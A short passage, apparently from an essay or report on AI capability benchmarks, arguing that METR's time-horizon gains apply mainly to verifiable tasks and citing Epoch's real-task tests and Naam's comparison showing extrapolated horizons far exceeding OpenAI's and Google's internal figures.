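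All of this applies to tasks whose answers a computer can check. In METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong also reports that Epoch gave six models, including the top two on its index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.
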